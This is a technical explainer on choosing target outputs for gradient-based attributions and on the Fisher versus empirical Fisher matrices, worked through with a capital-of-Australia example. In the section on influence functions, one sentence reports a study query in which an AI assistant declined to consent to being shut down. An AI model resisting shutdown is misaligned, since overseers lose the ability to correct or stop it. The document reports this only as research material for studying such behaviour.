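# Labels or the model's own predictions: which should gradient-based attributions use?

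## Where does a gradient-based attribution need a target output?

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a neural network's behaviour by differentiating a number that the network computed. They treat the derivatives as a measure of how responsible each input or component is for that number. For example, a word in the prompt gets a high score if small changes to it would change the number a lot. Researchers use these scores to find which prompt words, internal parts of the network and training documents contributed to an answer.

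Every gradient-based attribution method needs a number to differentiate, and a model that assigns probabilities to many possible outputs has many such numbers. One option is the probability of the label, meaning the correct output. For a language model, which predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the label is the token that actually comes next. The alternative is to use the predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities the model assigns to all possible outputs. The choice can reverse the sign of an attribution, even in a toy case.

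### From scores to probabilities to gradients

Suppose a language model is given the words "The capital of Australia is" and only three continuations are possible. The last layer of the network computes a raw score, or logit, for each, say 1.95 for Sydney, 0.69 for Canberra and 0 for Melbourne. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to give probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The text continues with "Canberra", so Canberra is the label. The model's top prediction is wrong, but it still gives the right answer a probability of 0.2.

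Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which for a single prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label. Here that is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61; if the model had given Canberra 0.7, it would have been 0.36. A gradient is the list of rates at which one number changes as each of the quantities it depends on changes. In training, the number is the loss and the quantities are the weights, the network's adjustable parameters, which the training algorithm adjusts to lower the loss. Attribution methods use gradients for another purpose, but they still need a single number to take the gradient of, so "the gradient of the answer" has no meaning until somebody chooses which number represents the answer.

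The effect is easiest to see at the logits. When one differentiates the logarithm of an output's probability, the logit of that output receives one minus its probability, and every other logit receives minus its own probability:

| Output chosen | Sydney logit | Canberra logit | Melbourne logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Canberra (the label) | −0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Melbourne | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.9 |

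Everything earlier in the network gets its gradient through these three numbers. A neuron that raises the model's output for Sydney and lowers its output for Canberra gets a positive attribution under the top row and a negative one under the middle row, even though the model is the same. The middle row is also the residual, the difference between the label and the model's predicted probabilities. If the model had given Canberra a probability of 0.999, every entry in that row would have been 0.001 or smaller in size, leaving almost no gradient for a label-based attribution.

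After choosing an output, one must still decide whether to differentiate its logit, probability or log probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) gives the example of an input that raises every logit by the same amount. The probabilities don't change, so the input has no effect on them but possibly a large effect on the logits. According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), attribution methods generally don't distinguish clearly between logits and probabilities. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, begin their reporting checklist with this issue. They ask authors to state exactly which number they attributed, and to confirm that two methods attributed the same number before reporting that the methods disagree.

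### What gets a score

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort attribution methods by the thing they score, and distinguish inputs, internal components and training data. Weights deserve a place of their own here, which makes four:

- Input attribution scores the words of a prompt or the pixels of an image by how strongly the chosen output responds to each.
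- Component attribution does the same for internal parts of the network, such as neurons or attention heads, using the gradient with respect to their activations.
- Weight attribution scores the learned parameters by how much the output would shift if they moved.
- Training-data attribution scores the examples the model learned from, usually by comparing the weight gradient on a training example with the weight gradient of the output under study.

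Definitions of gradient-based attribution often leave the target open. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses input attributions to steer language models, defines the simplest version as the gradient of "the model's output logit or loss function" with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token. The analyst can choose the logit of any output, but the ordinary training loss already uses the label as its target.

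### One method, several targets

Attributing to inputs or components usually requires an output only for the query, which is the output or behaviour whose causes the analyst wants to find. In *Circuit Tracing*, for instance, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a model the start of an invented acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and sampled the completion "DAG". They traced the contributions to that token back through the network.

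Training-data attribution also needs a target output for each training example, because it computes a gradient for each one. The documentation of TRAK, a data-attribution package, includes image-classification code that looks up the probability of each image's label and returns one minus that probability. For the capital-city sentence, the same rule would give 0.8, the Canberra entry in the table. Captum, a library of attribution tools, accepts one loss function for the training examples and, optionally, another for the test examples, so a user can set the two targets independently.

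Many methods also need a target output in a third place. They weigh the gradients by a curvature matrix, which describes how sharply the loss or the output distribution curves as the model's weights change, or they turn the same kind of information into an importance score for each weight. Building that matrix requires gradients, and computing those gradients requires target outputs.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest case of a method whose target is chosen differently each time. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted for more or less, and this work scaled them to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. One of its queries was a dialogue in which an AI assistant, told that the experiment was over, declined to consent to being shut down.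 The target was the log-probability of that reply given the prompt, because the researchers wanted to account for that behaviour. The reply is not a label in any corpus, and it need not be what the model under study would most likely have written, since the assistant was a fine-tuned model and the influence calculations ran on pretrained ones.

Grosse and colleagues used the gradient of the ordinary loss for the training examples, so the targets were the tokens that actually came next. For the curvature, they fed the real text into the network but sampled the target token at every position from the model's own distribution. They note that using the training labels as targets here would give the empirical Fisher matrix, whose properties are less favourable than those of the Fisher matrix they wanted.

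A method can consistently use different targets for these gradients because each serves a different purpose. The query target defines what the analyst is asking about. The training gradient represents how training pushed the weights, which was towards predicting the label, regardless of what the model itself predicted. The curvature measures how readily the model's outputs shift when its weights change, which is a property of the whole output distribution. So a method often can't be classified as simply using labels or predictions, and a paper that describes the choice in one sentence has probably described only one of its targets.

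### Five candidates, tried on Canberra

Using the label as the target means differentiating the log-probability of Canberra. This shows what raised or lowered the probability of the right answer, which helps explain why it was 0.2 rather than higher or lower. The label was the default target in image classification for years, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the output for the correct class as the usual choice. Using the label by default can confuse why the model made its prediction with why it gave the right answer some probability. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) ask why a model predicted a token, but their formulas define that token as the next one in the text. For the capital-city sentence, this amounts to asking why the model predicted Canberra, when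 it actually predicted Sydney.

The target can be the *most probable output*, which here is Sydney, so the attribution explains the mistake. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of the field, defines the predicted class as the one with the highest score. This choice needs no label, so it suits unannotated text. But when the probabilities are close, such as 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, a trivial change in the model would switch the target to another city and could change the explanation completely.

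*One sampled label.* An analyst can sample the target from the model's distribution, which would give Sydney in about seven draws out of ten, Canberra in two and Melbourne in one. The attribution then explains whichever city was drawn, and a repeat run may explain another. This makes sampling a poor way to explain a single sentence, unless the sampled output is itself the thing to be explained, as with "DAG". Over thousands of sentences the randomness averages out, and sampling approximates the next option with little computation.

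*An expectation over all outputs* weights every city by its probability. A plain average of the gradients is always zero. In the Sydney column of the table, 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0, and the other columns cancel in the same way. Methods of this type therefore multiply gradient entries together before averaging, so that positive and negative entries no longer cancel. The result measures how much the whole 0.7/0.2/0.1 split depends on some part of the model, but not whether that part favours Sydney or Canberra.

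In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel build their method on this expectation because, they argue, the gradient of a loss reflects only a small part of the predictive distribution. The expectation takes a lot of computation, since a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. They reduce the computation by differentiating a few random mixtures of all the log-probabilities.

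Other methods cover most or all of the distribution. The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) traces contributions to the ten most likely next tokens, or to as many as make up 95 per cent of the probability, whichever set is smaller. Sydney and Canberra together make up only 90 per cent, so Melbourne would be included too. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) searches for the part of a network, at a given size, that best approximates the model's full output. It finds that a small part, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the head of the distribution, which contains the most likely tokens. This suggests that an explanation of the top answer can be much smaller than an explanation of everything the model predicted.

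The target can be a contrast between two outputs. Subtracting the Canberra row of the table from the Sydney row gives +1 for Sydney, −1 for Canberra and 0 for Melbourne, and the probabilities cancel. The result corresponds to the difference between the Sydney and Canberra logits, and the gradient of that difference explains why the model scored Sydney above Canberra. Anything that raises the logits of all Australian cities equally cancels out.

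Yin and Neubig argue for contrasts using the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". Ordinary attributions tend to give most of the credit to the word just before the gap, "from", which explains why a verb in "-ing" follows but not why that verb is "barking". Contrasting "barking" with "crying" moves the credit to "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" moves the credit to "stop". Contrasts are also common in work on internal components. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score neurons by their effect on the gap between two forms of a verb, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". A contrast can also combine the label and the prediction in one target, as Sydney against Canberra does.

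### When label and prediction part company

If a model is right and nearly certain, the label, the top prediction and almost any sampled label are the same token, so the choice between them matters much less. One variant of Matena and Raffel's method uses less compute and differentiates the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They point out that its gradients match those of the loss wherever the prediction is correct. Earlier researchers who grouped examples by their loss gradients used only cases where the model predicted the next token correctly and with little uncertainty. Matena and Raffel object that this restriction skewed the results heavily towards simple linguistic behaviour.

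A model's prediction can differ from the label because the model is wrong, as with Sydney, but it can also differ because the input is ambiguous. For example, "barking", "crying" and "walking" are all reasonable things to stop a dog from doing, and a given text contains only one of them. Even a perfect model would spread its probability over several words, while the label is a single sample from what people might have written.

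Labels are sometimes wrong. If a web page in the training data gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the label is Sydney, but a model that has learned the correct capital will predict Canberra. Zhang and colleagues list detecting mislabelled examples among the uses of training-data attribution. This use requires the label in the calculation, because the mismatch between the label and the prediction is the evidence of an error.

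Grosse and colleagues point out that developers typically stop training before the weights reach an optimum, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting, which is when a model fits chance patterns in its training data. Residuals therefore also remain on examples the model has already seen.

Yin and Neubig measure such gaps across a body of text with a confusion score. For a pair of words, the score is the sum of the probabilities the model gives to the second word wherever the first is the true one, divided by the number of sentences. The capital-city sentence would add 0.7 to the sum for Canberra and Sydney, and 0.1 to the sum for Canberra and Melbourne.

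## How do the Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher differ?

The Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher are both averages of squared gradients over the same inputs, and researchers use both as curvature matrices. They differ only in the target outputs. The Fisher matrix averages over all the model's possible outputs, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, while the empirical Fisher uses only the label. In the capital-city example, the model gave Sydney a probability of 0.7, Canberra 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1, so its Fisher matrix includes all three cities and its empirical Fisher includes only Canberra, the label.

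### The formulas and their names

Let θ be the network's weights, and let s(x, y) be the score of output y for input x, which is the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to θ. For a dataset of N inputs xₙ with labels yₙ, the Fisher matrix is

F = (1/N) Σₙ Σ_y p(y|xₙ) s(xₙ, y) s(xₙ, y)ᵀ

and the empirical Fisher is

F̃ = (1/N) Σₙ s(xₙ, yₙ) s(xₙ, yₙ)ᵀ

The outer product s sᵀ is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, and each cell holds the product of two entries of the score. The diagonal cells hold the squares of the entries. Researchers often compute only the diagonal, because the full matrix for a model with a billion weights has a billion billion cells.

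*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains that the term "empirical Fisher" has two meanings. In statistics, the Fisher information averages over all possible inputs and outputs. Nobody knows the true distribution of inputs, such as every sentence that people might write, so in practice researchers average over the inputs in a dataset. Authors close to statistics call the resulting matrix the "empirical Fisher", even though its outputs still come from the model. Machine-learning researchers call that matrix the Fisher, and use "empirical Fisher" for the version that replaces the model's outputs with the dataset's labels.

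| Inputs | Outputs | Name in statistics | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | Model's distribution | Fisher | No separate name |
| Dataset | Model's distribution | Empirical Fisher | Fisher |
| Dataset | Labels | No separate name | Empirical Fisher |

Kunstner and colleagues consider the statisticians' usage more accurate, but adopt the machine-learning usage because their readers know it. Calling the label version the "empirical Fisher" wrongly suggests that it estimates the Fisher matrix from a sample. Such an estimate would need outputs drawn from the model's distribution, but the labels come from the data.

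Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, complains that people often call the empirical Fisher, which uses labels, the Fisher or even the Gauss-Newton matrix. Programmers have also used labels when reimplementing algorithms designed for the Fisher matrix, including its compressed form, K-FAC. The word "Fisher" in a paper or software library can therefore refer to either matrix, so readers have to check whether the target outputs were labels or came from the model's own predictions.

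### Why the average score is zero

The logit gradients for the three cities all follow one formula. In a softmax model, log p(y|x) is the logit of y minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and the gradient of that logarithm is the list of probabilities. The score at the logits is therefore

e_y − p

where p is the list of probabilities and e_y is a list with a 1 for output y and a 0 for everything else. For Canberra this is (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1).

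The score, e_y − p, averages to zero over the model's own predictions, because output y occurs with probability p(y) and so the average of e_y is p. This is Bartlett's first identity, and it holds for any model that assigns probabilities, with or without a softmax. In general, p(y) times the gradient of log p(y) is the gradient of p(y). Adding these up over all outputs gives the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1.

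The scores therefore average to zero for every weight, whether or not the model relies on it, so the cancellation in the capital-city example did not depend on the particular numbers used. A method that doesn't use labels must either use another target or square the scores before averaging them.

Labels prevent the cancellation by giving the outputs unequal weight. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, show this for several ways of training a language model, including on example answers and on rewards. In each case the expected gradient is an average of the model's scores, each multiplied by a number that depends on the output. When the model is trained on example answers, that number is the output's probability in the data divided by its probability under the model, minus one. If the data always have Canberra, the numbers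 are −1 for Sydney, 4 for Canberra and −1 for Melbourne, and the average is (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1), which equals the label gradient.

### Squaring the scores

The average outer product of the scores doesn't cancel. Expanding (e_y − p)(e_y − p)ᵀ gives four terms. The average of e_y e_yᵀ is diag(p), a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the other three terms combine to −ppᵀ. At the logits, then, the Fisher matrix is

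diag(p) − ppᵀ

This formula uses only the model's probabilities. The empirical Fisher at the logits is the outer product of the single list (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1) with itself. The two matrices for the capital-city sentence have these entries:

| Pair of logits | Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney with itself | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Canberra with itself | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Melbourne with itself | 0.09 | 0.01 |
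| Sydney and Canberra | −0.14 | −0.56 |
| Sydney and Melbourne | −0.07 | +0.07 |
| Canberra and Melbourne | −0.02 | −0.08 |

The largest diagonal entry belongs to Sydney's logit in the Fisher matrix and to Canberra's in the empirical Fisher. The entry for Sydney and Melbourne also changes sign. It is negative in the Fisher matrix because raising one city's logit lowers the other's probability. It is positive in the empirical Fisher because, with Canberra as the label, both cities are wrong answers and the gradient pushes both logits down.

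The diagonal entries add up to the squared length of the score, a convenient measure of overall size. The squared length is 0.14 for Sydney, 1.14 for Canberra and 1.34 for Melbourne, because a less likely output has a longer score. The Fisher matrix weights these by the model's probabilities, which gives 0.7 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 1.14 + 0.1 × 1.34 = 0.46. Using only the label, Canberra, gives 1.14, about two and a half times as much. If the text had wrongly continued with "Sydney", the label would have given 0.14, less than a third of the Fisher value, even with the same model and prompt.

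The empirical Fisher also covers fewer directions. Martens notes that its rank (the number of independent directions in which it isn't zero) can't exceed the number of examples, because each example contributes only one score. The Fisher matrix can have a higher rank, because each example contributes a score for every possible output. For the three cities, the Fisher matrix has rank two at the logits, since raising all three logits by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

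### The same matrix from the curvature of the loss

The Fisher matrix is an average of squared gradients, but it is also called a curvature matrix because diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits. The gradient of that loss is p − e_y. Differentiating again removes the label, because e_y is a constant, and leaves the rate at which the probabilities change with the logits, which is diag(p) − ppᵀ. The losses for Canberra and Sydney therefore have different slopes at the current logits but the same curvature.

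In *Sophia*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) build an optimizer for language models, an algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, which takes smaller steps where the loss curves sharply. Since the curvature at the logits doesn't depend on the label, they can replace the real label with one drawn from the model. Bartlett's second identity then applies, so the average Hessian of the loss equals the average outer product of the loss gradient with itself. This equality isn't guaranteed when the gradients are computed with real labels.

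To get from the logits to the weights one needs the Jacobian J, a table of how fast each logit changes with each weight. The chain rule turns the score at the logits into the score at the weights, Jᵀ(e_y − p). For one input, the Fisher matrix becomes

Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

and the empirical Fisher becomes Jᵀ(e_y − p)(e_y − p)ᵀJ. The Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights has an extra term:

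Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J + Σ_k (p − e_y)_k ∇²z_k

Here z_k is the k-th logit, and ∇²z_k is its curvature with respect to the weights. The extra term multiplies this curvature by the gap between prediction and label, and only this term depends on the label. Dropping it leaves the Gauss-Newton matrix, which therefore equals the Fisher matrix. The extra term also averages to zero over labels drawn from the model, because the average gap is then zero. The Fisher matrix is therefore the average Hessian of the loss when the labels are drawn from the model.

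The equality with the Gauss-Newton matrix has a condition, which Martens spells out. The output distribution must belong to an exponential family, and the network must output its natural parameters. That means the log-probability has the form

log p(y) = zᵀT(y) − log Z(z)

where z is the network's output, T(y) is some function of y, and Z(z) makes the probabilities add up to one. The observed output y appears only in a term that is linear in z, so differentiating twice removes it. Logits with a softmax meet the condition, and so does a network that predicts the mean of a normal distribution and trains on squared error. Martens gives a network that predicts both the mean and the logarithm of the variance as a counterexample. Its loss can curve downwards as well as upwards, so the usual definition of the Gauss-Newton matrix breaks down, while the Fisher matrix still exists.

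One also has to count the softmax as part of the loss rather than as the network's last layer. Otherwise, the loss takes probabilities as its input, and its second derivative depends on the label again.

### What a single weight's Fisher value measures

Zhang and colleagues show that, at each prediction, a weight's Fisher value (its entry on the diagonal) is the variance of the rates at which it changes the logits, with each output counted in proportion to its probability. A weight that raises the logits of all three cities equally has a Fisher value of zero, while one that raises only Sydney's logit, at a rate of one, has a value of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

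They give the example of the prompt "She drank a cup of", where "tea" and "coffee" are both plausible. A combination of weights that makes the model favour liquids in general makes both words more likely but hardly changes the choice between them, so its Fisher value is small. To see how common this is, they measured the same variance in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open language model, once with the model's probabilities and once with every token in the vocabulary counted equally. The average over all weights was about 22 millionths with the model's probabilities and about 141 millionths with equal ones. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the first figure was only 4 per cent of the second. Likely tokens tend to respond to a weight in similar ways, and a Fisher value depends heavily on which outputs are counted in the average.

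A weight's Fisher value also limits its gradient for any label. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected gradient can't exceed the square root of the Fisher value times a factor that measures how far the training signal departs from the model's own distribution. In the capital-city example that factor is 2, so the gradient at Canberra's logit can be at most 2 × √0.16 = 0.8, which is its actual value. If a weight's Fisher value is zero, its gradient is zero for every output to which the model assigns nonzero probability, and so is its entry in the empirical Fisher. But a weight can have a zero entry in the empirical Fisher and a nonzero Fisher value, because it can move probability between two other outputs without changing the label's probability.

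### How far the predictions move

One can also derive the Fisher matrix without a loss, from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The KL divergence takes the ratio of each output's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the first distribution. It is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

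Suppose one moves the weights by a small amount d and compares the new predictions with the old ones. Expanding the KL divergence in powers of d gives a constant, a linear term and a quadratic term. The constant is zero because the comparison starts from two identical distributions. The linear term is d times the average score, with a minus sign, so it is zero as well. By Bartlett's second identity, the quadratic term is

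½ dᵀFd

The Fisher matrix is thus the Hessian of the KL divergence from the current model. Martens adds that the order of the two distributions in the divergence doesn't matter for small changes.

Raising Sydney's logit by 0.1 changes the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.721, 0.186 and 0.093, a KL divergence of 0.00104. The Fisher matrix gives an estimate of ½ × 0.21 × 0.1², or 0.00105, which is very close to the actual value. Using the empirical Fisher's entry of 0.49 in the same formula gives 0.00245, more than twice the actual value.

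For a change d, the empirical Fisher F̃ gives dᵀF̃d, which is, to first order, the squared change in the label's log-probability, averaged over the dataset. For example, raising Sydney's logit by 0.1 lowers Canberra's log-probability by about 0.07, and 0.07² = 0.0049, twice the 0.00245 above. The Fisher matrix averages the squared change in log-probability over all the outputs the model might produce, not just the label. An analyst who cares about how well the model does on known answers may want the label version, but measuring how much the model's behaviour depends on a weight requires counting the other outputs too.

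### A confident prediction

The two matrices differ most when the model is nearly sure. For example, if a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability p = 0.99, using a single logit, the score at that logit is 1 − p for "yes" and −p for "no". The Fisher value is p(1 − p) = 0.0099. The empirical Fisher value is 0.01² = 0.0001 if the label is "yes" and 0.99² = 0.9801 if it is "no". The empirical Fisher is therefore 99 times too small when the label agrees with the model and 99 times too large when it disagrees.

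Over many such questions these errors can cancel. If exactly one label in a hundred disagrees, the average is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099, the Fisher value. This happens when the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. If the model has memorised its training labels and none disagrees, the average stays at 0.0001. If five in a hundred disagree, it rises to about 0.049, five times the Fisher value. Kunstner and colleagues similarly say that how close the matrices are depends on how close the model is to the process that generated the data. They doubt that models usually get close enough for the substitution to be safe.

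### Computing the Fisher matrix or sampling it

The formula for the Fisher matrix sums over every possible output, so calculating it directly for a language model requires a separate gradient for each token in the vocabulary at every position in the text.

Some uses only require multiplying the Fisher matrix by a given vector, for instance to measure how much the predictions depend on a particular change in the weights. Martens describes an exact way to do this that takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. It calculates how the vector would change the logits, multiplies the result by diag(p) − ppᵀ, and backpropagates that through the network. However, this method doesn't give the diagonal, and many attribution methods need the diagonal or a compressed version of the matrix.

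The usual solution is to draw an output from the model's distribution for each input and use it as the label. The squared gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix. In *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) call gradients computed this way "would-be" gradients, because they use labels that the example might have had.

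An attribution method that starts from a finished model computes one gradient per label, whether the label is real or sampled from the model's predictions, so both take the same amount of computation. Real labels save computation only during training, when the optimizer has already computed their gradients. Even then, the extra computation for sampled labels can be small. Liu and colleagues re-estimate the curvature every ten steps using half the batch, which lengthened the average step from 3.25 to 3.42 seconds for a model with 770 million weights.

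Sampling adds noise. For the yes-or-no question, a single draw gives either 0.0001 or 0.9801, the same two values as a real label, but the draws come up "no" once in a hundred times on average, whatever the data look like. The estimate therefore depends on a few rare draws. In a batch of 100 such questions, there is a 37 per cent chance that every draw is "yes", which leaves the estimate at 0.0001. Bringing the typical error down to a tenth of the true value would take about 9,700 draws.

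Trained networks are often this confident. *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning* (2021) describes an experiment that drew many outputs for one fixed input from a trained network and a random one. The trained network's outputs varied very little. Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, derive limits on the variance of two common estimators of the diagonal and conclude that this variance shouldn't be neglected. They find that it depends on how nonlinear the network is in different groups of weights, so one layer may need more draws than another.

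More draws per input or more inputs reduce the noise in the sampled matrix. Dangel and colleagues show that in a small test network, this matrix converges to the exact one as the number of draws grows. More data also reduce the random error in the empirical Fisher, but the empirical Fisher converges to a different matrix unless the model matches the data.

### Batches and passages

Software for training networks usually returns the average gradient of a whole batch, because storing a separate gradient for each example takes a lot of memory. Squaring that average produces cross terms, which are products of the gradients of different examples. If the labels are sampled from the model, these cross terms average to zero, because the draws are independent and each example's gradient averages to zero. Liu and colleagues therefore square the batch gradient and multiply by the batch size to get an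 unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix's diagonal.

With real labels, squaring a batch's average gradient adds an unwanted term to the empirical Fisher. Morwani, Shapira and colleagues (2024) give the formula in *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner*. For a batch of B examples, B times the outer product of the average gradient with itself equals, in expectation, the empirical Fisher plus B − 1 times the outer product of the overall mean gradient with itself. In a batch of 256, that last outer product is counted 255 times. It vanishes only where the mean gradient is zero, as at an exact minimum of the loss.

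Morwani and colleagues also compared the curvature estimates of Shampoo, an optimizer that stores each layer's curvature as two small matrices, with the Gauss-Newton matrix on several datasets and networks. With real labels, the match stayed good throughout training when they used one example at a time, which surprised them, but it deteriorated with batches of 256. The single-example result is limited evidence for using labels, because they scored the match by cosine similarity, which ignores a matrix's overall size. An estimate 99 times too small could still have scored perfectly.

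In a language model, cross terms arise even within a single passage. The log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its score is the sum of the token scores, and squaring that sum multiplies scores from different positions. For their influence functions, Grosse and colleagues fed real text into the network and sampled a next token independently at each position from the model's predictions. Each cross term then averages to the product of two mean scores, both of which are zero, so one gradient for the whole passage gives an unbiased estimate of the sum of the Fisher matrices at its tokens.

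There is no such guarantee with the real next tokens, because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. For example, a passage might name Canberra as the capital three times, with the model giving the same probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 each time and the weights acting on the logits in the same way. The three label scores are then identical, so their sum has a squared length of 9 × 1.14 = 10.26. Squaring each score separately and adding the results would give 3 × 1.14 = 3.42, and the Fisher value is 3 × 0.46 = 1.38. Computing each token's gradient separately would remove the cross terms, but it would take much more computation and still leave the difference between 3.42 and 1.38.

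A third option is to sample the whole passage from the model. The draws are then no longer independent, because each token becomes part of the context for the next. Zhang and colleagues prove that the cross terms still vanish on average. Given the tokens so far, the earlier scores are fixed and the next token's score averages to zero, so their products do too. Any one passage will still have cross terms, which cancel only over many passages.

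Generated text and fixed text give different Fisher matrices, though, because one averages over contexts the model wrote and the other over contexts people wrote. If the model's own text is more predictable, its Fisher values will tend to be smaller, since p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 for an even choice to 0.0099 for a prediction with 99 per cent confidence.

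## When do labels give a misleading picture of curvature?

Most of the evidence comes from research on optimization. An ordinary training step moves the weights against the gradient g of the loss. A preconditioned step moves them along −B⁻¹g, where B is a curvature matrix, so the weights move less in directions where the loss curves sharply and more where it is nearly flat. When B is the Fisher matrix, the method is natural gradient descent. Many optimizers use the empirical Fisher instead, because it is built from the label gradients that training already computes. Influence functions multiply gradients by the same kind of inverse, so an error in B affects them too.

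Kunstner and colleagues concluded that the arguments for this substitution don't justify it. They don't deny that optimizers built on label gradients work well, but they argue that the empirical Fisher doesn't generally measure curvature and that the optimizers' success needs another explanation.

### A Gauss-Newton matrix in form only

One argument for the empirical Fisher is that it is itself a Gauss-Newton matrix. The general construction writes the loss on each example as a(b(θ)), an outer function a applied to an inner function b of the weights. It keeps the curvature of a and drops the curvature of b, so the result depends on where one splits the loss. In the usual split, b produces the logits and a turns them into a loss, which gives the Fisher matrix. But one can also let b be the probability of the label and let a be −log. The second derivative of −log b is 1/b², which is also the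 square of its first derivative. The part that remains is therefore

(1/b²) ∇b ∇bᵀ

which is the outer product of the label's score with itself. Averaging this over the examples gives the empirical Fisher.

Kunstner and colleagues agree that the algebra is correct but object to the choice of split. A Gauss-Newton matrix is useful because the part it drops, the curvature of b multiplied by the slope of a, gets smaller as the model improves. In the usual split, the slope of a is the residual. They prove that the gap between the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix is then limited by the total size of the residuals and by how sharply the network's outputs can curve, so the gap is zero when the fit is perfect. In the other split, b is a probability and the slope of a is −1/b. Since b can't exceed 1, the size of the slope is always at least 1, and the error bound no longer holds.

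In the capital-city example, the empirical Fisher entry for Canberra's logit is 0.64 and the part that the second split drops is −0.48, which add up to the true curvature of 0.16. If a model instead answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.999, the empirical Fisher is 0.000001 and the dropped part is 0.000998, so the empirical Fisher leaves out almost all the curvature.

Least squares gives an even clearer case. Suppose a model predicts a number f, the label is y, the residual is r = f − y, and the loss is half of r². Summed over the examples, the three matrices are

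Hessian = Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ + Σ r ∇²f

Fisher = Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ

empirical Fisher = Σ r² ∇f ∇fᵀ

As the residuals shrink, the Fisher matrix approaches the Hessian, while the empirical Fisher approaches zero. In linear regression, where ∇f is the list of input features, cutting every residual from 1 to 0.1 makes the empirical Fisher 100 times smaller but leaves the curvature of the loss unchanged. Weighting each example by its squared residual r² also distorts the balance between examples. An outlier with a residual of 10 counts 100 times as much in the empirical Fisher as an example with the same features and a residual of 1, although both contribute equally to the true curvature.

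Kunstner and colleagues propose a stricter definition of a Gauss-Newton matrix. When the loss is split into an outer function a and an inner function b, they require that the slope of a can in principle reach zero on each example. The usual split meets this condition, but the one behind the empirical Fisher doesn't.

### Accurate models with the wrong probabilities

Another common argument, that the two matrices converge at a minimum of the loss if the model fits the data well, holds only under two conditions, according to Kunstner and colleagues. The model must be correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its weights reproduces the true probabilities exactly, and there must be enough data to find that setting. The labels behave like draws from the model only when both conditions are met.

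They demonstrate this with logistic regression on 1,000 points in a plane, divided into two classes. Logistic regression assumes that the points of both classes spread out in the same way. In one dataset they do, and the empirical Fisher is close to the Fisher matrix at the minimum. In a second dataset, one class has three times the variance of the other, and in a third, the two clouds of points tilt in different directions. In both, the two matrices differ at the minimum, and more data wouldn't make them converge.

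The misspecified models also classified more points correctly, at least 85 per cent against 73 per cent for the correctly specified model. A high test score is no evidence that labels can stand in for the model's predictions, because accuracy depends mostly on how much the two clouds overlap, while the matrices' agreement depends on whether the predicted probabilities are right.

Labels can give the wrong curvature even when the model's predictions are right. In one linear regression example, the model assumes that the noise has a variance of 1, but the true variance is 2. With enough data the model finds the correct line, but the average squared residual is 2, so the empirical Fisher stays at twice the Fisher matrix.

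A large neural network can represent almost any set of probabilities, which makes correct specification more plausible. But its flexibility also makes it much harder to have enough data, because the network can fit its training labels almost perfectly, including labels that the true distribution would produce only some of the time.

### How fast curvature fades as the fit improves

Kunstner and colleagues say that when a network fits all its training labels, the label gradients and the empirical Fisher are close to zero, while the Hessian is generally nonzero. The contrast is this sharp in least squares because the Fisher matrix doesn't depend on the residuals. But with cross-entropy, which language models use, the curvature shrinks too.

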